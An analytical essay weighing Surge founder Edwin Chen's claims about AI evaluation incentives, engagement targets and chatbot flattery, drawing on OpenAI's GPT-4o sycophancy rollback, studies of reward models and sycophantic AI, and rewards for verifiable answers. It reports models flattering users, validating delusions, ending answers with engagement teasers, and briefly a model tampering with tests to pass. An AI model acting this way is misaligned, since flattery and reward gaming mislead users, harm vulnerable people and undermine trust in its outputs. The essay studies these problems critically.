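Surge sells expert judgment to AI labs, and Arena offers them a cheaper substitute. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters* describes Arena as a "$100M/year" business in which 5 million people a month do for free what other companies pay contractors and PhDs to do. A commenter in jumploops's thread noted that Arena had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Surge is the larger business, with revenue above $1 billion, but it would benefit if labs stopped trusting free votes.

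Chen says that having no venture investors frees Surge from chasing short-term growth. That removes one source of pressure, but the company still earns its money from the remedy he recommends. He also praises Anthropic, a Surge customer. In one post, Surge AI said it was glad to see its benchmarks used in the releases of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and invited other labs to have their models evaluated.

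The rankings show no sign that Surge tilted its writing leaderboard towards Anthropic. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro led at launch, and three Gemini models still ranked above the best Claude model on Surge AI's *Leaderboards* page in April 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because Google is a customer too.

Arena has the opposite interest, because it sells evaluations built on crowd votes and gains if labs trust those votes. Its founders also ran the 2024 study that found high agreement between crowd votes and experts, though they at least described their comparisons and reported how often the experts agreed with each other.

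Readers can calculate the area of the cake pan themselves, and they can read the Rita Mae Brown stories and decide which is better. Surge's commercial interest matters most for the 52% figure, because readers have to take it on trust. Publishing the 500 votes with each judge's verdict would let outsiders check it.

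## Engagement targets, flattery and the incentive to be correct

Chen's other argument is about usage figures. If a company judges its chatbot by sessions or minutes, the team records a few more minutes of use when the model always offers another improvement to an email than when it tells the user to stop and send it.

Chen compares this with social media. He told Every that Facebook could have suggested restaurants and films for friends to enjoy together, but it optimized for keeping people on the site, scrolling and liking posts.

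The comparison with social media feeds is imperfect because a feed can show more ads the longer someone scrolls, while a chatbot subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more the longer they chat. A chatbot company still has reasons to care about usage, since people who rarely open a product tend to cancel, and investors like growth.

### Teasers at the end of answers

Chen's examples from June 2026, the "weird trick" for staying warm in Tokyo and the secrets about mice and rats, are anecdotes about a model he wouldn't name. But ChatGPT did use similar teasers. On 16 March 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reports that its writer, who had already published instructions for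 turning the teasers off, noticed the difference a day after the update.

A teaser is worse than an ordinary offer of help because it holds something back. If the model had a useful tip for staying warm in Tokyo, it could have included that tip in the answer.

OpenAI's note doesn't explain where the habit came from. The Decoder, summarizing a report by The Information, describes follow-up suggestions as a standard engagement tactic. It says that growth targets had begun to affect post-training, when a lab tunes a model's behavior, and that some OpenAI employees objected. This is the closest anyone has come to linking the suggestions to a target. The report doesn't measure whether the suggestions made conversations longer. OpenAI could test that by removing them for half its users.

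### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The evidence about flattery is much better. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

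OpenAI trains its chat models on a mixture of reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

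Suppose, in a made-up example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. In this way, a lab can push a model into flattery without meaning to, even while the main signal is still more than half of the reward.

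Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test against the old version, the small group of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. In the longer account, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let problems of personality or honesty block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI already had a written rule against flattery, but it had not been enough. As Fortune pointed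 out, the Model Spec told models to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

The episode strongly supports Chen's claim that models learn to satisfy whatever their makers measure. It also gives some support to his preference for expert judging, since a few testers noticed something that users' ratings hadn't shown. But the reward OpenAI describes is based on approval of a single answer, not time spent, and someone can click thumbs-up and then close the app. Training on those clicks teaches a model to please people, which could make conversations longer or shorter.

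Engagement became a factor later, when OpenAI decided whether to launch. Its A/B tests also looked at "usage patterns", a term the company didn't define. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a version labeled "HH" internally became the favorite because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because it would be worse for OpenAI to have overruled a specific warning than to have ignored a vague one.

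The Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Such cases show why flattery can be far more serious than an annoying tone, but not how often it causes harm. OpenAI says it is still unclear to what extent chatbots cause these crises.

### Why flattery gets good ratings

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, looked for the same bias in the data that labs use for RLHF. They had GPT-4 label the features of each answer in about 15,000 pairs that people had compared, then fitted a regression to predict which answer people chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors.

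They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a well-written answer that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the reward model still scored the sycophantic answer higher about 45% of the time. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* cites this work when discussing the GPT-4o episode. Claude 2 is long out of date, but the study helps explain how OpenAI could make a model sycophantic by adding a signal as innocuous as a thumbs-up.

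In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, released in October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a less flattering one. Those who used the sycophantic model were surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

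That last result connects flattery with engagement. If people go back to the model that takes their side, a company that chooses model versions by how often users return will tend to choose ones that flatter, even if it doesn't intend to. Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. The Times's report about HH covers what users did, but it is second-hand and gives no figures. The two sources agree well enough to make this the most convincing part of Chen's engagement argument.

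### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI denies trying to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people finish what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI was more direct in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

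The published reporting doesn't contradict that sentence, but the sentence leaves a lot out. OpenAI also said in its August 2025 post that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and that it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The Times reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In October 2025, according to Gizmodo's summary of the same investigation, executives set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Chen's guess that labs may be aiming for a billion daily users was close. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes an internal target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which OpenAI missed.

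A company can reach a goal like a 5% increase in daily users with very small changes in how often people use its product. Suppose ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users who open it on three days a week on average, or about 343 million users on a typical day. To add 5%, each person would need to open it on one extra day every six or seven weeks. A warmer tone might do that, but so might faster answers or fewer mistakes. A daily-user target therefore tempts a company to flatter people, but flattery isn't the only way to meet it, and keeping someone in a conversation for another hour doesn't count toward it.

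According to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Staff called this method "local user preference optimization". The resulting model increased the number of daily users, which one person who worked on it described as a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too heavily on these signals could make the model unsafe.

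The same article quotes a December 2025 memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He called for "better use of user signals" to achieve goals such as topping Arena. The memo is better evidence that labs chase leaderboards than the accounts of the unnamed researchers Chen cites. It also shows OpenAI returning, seven months after the GPT-4o episode, to the kind of signal that had caused it. The company says it has since limited the influence of user feedback on training and balances it with expert review.

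Advertising may add to the pressure. OpenAI planned to test ads at the bottom of ChatGPT's answers, so more answers would mean more places to put ads. The company promised that ads would not influence the answers. That promise would prohibit ChatGPT from recommending a product because its maker is a sponsor, but it would not prohibit ending every reply with a reason to ask another question.

Heavy use isn't obviously good for people, either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, describe research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Still, the researchers suggested break reminders, which OpenAI didn't add until months later.

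### Shipper's objection

Shipper argued to Chen that feeds exploit reflexes while chatbots serve stated wishes, and gave his own Instagram ads as an example. They show him skin conditions he doesn't have, because he always pauses on them in disgust. ChatGPT and Claude have access to much more than how long he looks at something. They can use what he is reading, what is on his calendar and what he has asked them to do to serve the wishes he would endorse.

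This is a good account of what happens inside a conversation. If Shipper asks for a shorter email, he will probably get one, whereas nobody can ask a feed for fewer skin diseases by lingering on an ad that shows one. But he leaves out training, where signals such as thumbs-up clicks, quick choices between two answers and return visits are closer to his pause on the ad than to a stated wish. Few people would ask a chatbot to tell them they were right about a quarrel, yet Cheng's participants preferred the one that did.

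Giving a model more information about a user may not reduce flattery. OpenAI found that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Chen turns memory features off because he finds that models overemphasize details he mentioned once. Shipper himself acknowledged that chatbots might not have gone bad yet.

### Rewards for correct answers

Chen's broadest worry is that labs are producing slop instead of curing cancer or solving poverty. But user ratings are only one way to train a model, and labs have a better method for many scientific and technical problems.

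A lab can have a model try to fix a programming bug, for example, 16 times. A program runs the tests on each attempt and awards 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. One common training method then subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all 16 fail, every attempt is average and the model learns nothing, so the lab needs problems that the model can solve at least occasionally.

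Flattery doesn't help a model pass a test run by a program. Willison told the New York Times Magazine that developers can demand that AI agents test their code to see whether it runs. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one, or check each step of a proof the model writes in a formal language.

These rewards also have weaknesses. A model might tamper with the tests or, in one of Chen's examples, fail 50 times and then reach the right number by luck. He wants labs to consider how a model reached its answer as well. Still, a lab that optimizes hard for these rewards mostly gets more correct answers, while one that optimizes for user ratings may get more flattery.

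### Has slop displaced serious work?

The results of 2026 make that hard to believe, at least for mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only slightly faster than n. Chen told Every that the mathematician Timothy Gowers at first misread the result as a proof of the conjecture and thought it would soon "be all over for mathematicians". Gowers was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had found a counterexample.

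The relief ended before the year was over. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed.

Progress is slower in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial in September 2026. The trial, which tests whether the drug works in a large group of patients, could still fail. Insilico also isn't a chatbot company, so its progress is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic would have achieved with different priorities.

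OpenAI could work on making its models popular and good at mathematics at the same time because it used different training for each. The Journal reported that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. OpenAI was separately building reasoning models, starting with o1 in September 2024, which were good at hard questions but often too slow for jobs like drafting an email. A lab can therefore make its chatbot more appealing without changing how well it does mathematics.

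The two aims compete for staff and computing power. The Journal describes years of tension between researchers who want to build AGI and executives who want a better ChatGPT, though an OpenAI spokeswoman said there was no conflict. But the code red mostly affected other products. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* lists advertising and a personal assistant among the delayed projects, and Altman also called for an eight-week pause on Sora, the video generator that Chen had used as a test of a lab's values. The Erdős result came about five months later. It might have come sooner if OpenAI had ignored daily users altogether, or later if ChatGPT had brought in less money for computing.

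When the host of Lenny's Podcast suggested that entertaining products could pay for better models, Chen asked whether you would sell tabloids to fund another newspaper. This is a reasonable moral objection, but it is a retreat from the claim that entertaining products keep companies from building better models.

We can learn much less about a model's everyday advice from its proofs and working code. If someone asks whether to leave a job or confront a brother about money, a lab can't run a test program to check the answer, and the person's approval is the easiest signal to collect. Chen made a related point about benchmarks in December 2025, saying that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still struggled to read PDFs. Kahn's newsletter reported the Riemann proof alongside news that many models remain poor at basic office tasks.

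Labs can build better measures for advice, but they are slow and expensive. OpenAI had more than 90 physicians help write scoring guides for long conversations, including ones with people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI said that changes to GPT-5 had cut replies that fell short of its own mental health guidelines by 65%. Most questions about work or family will never get this kind of expert attention.
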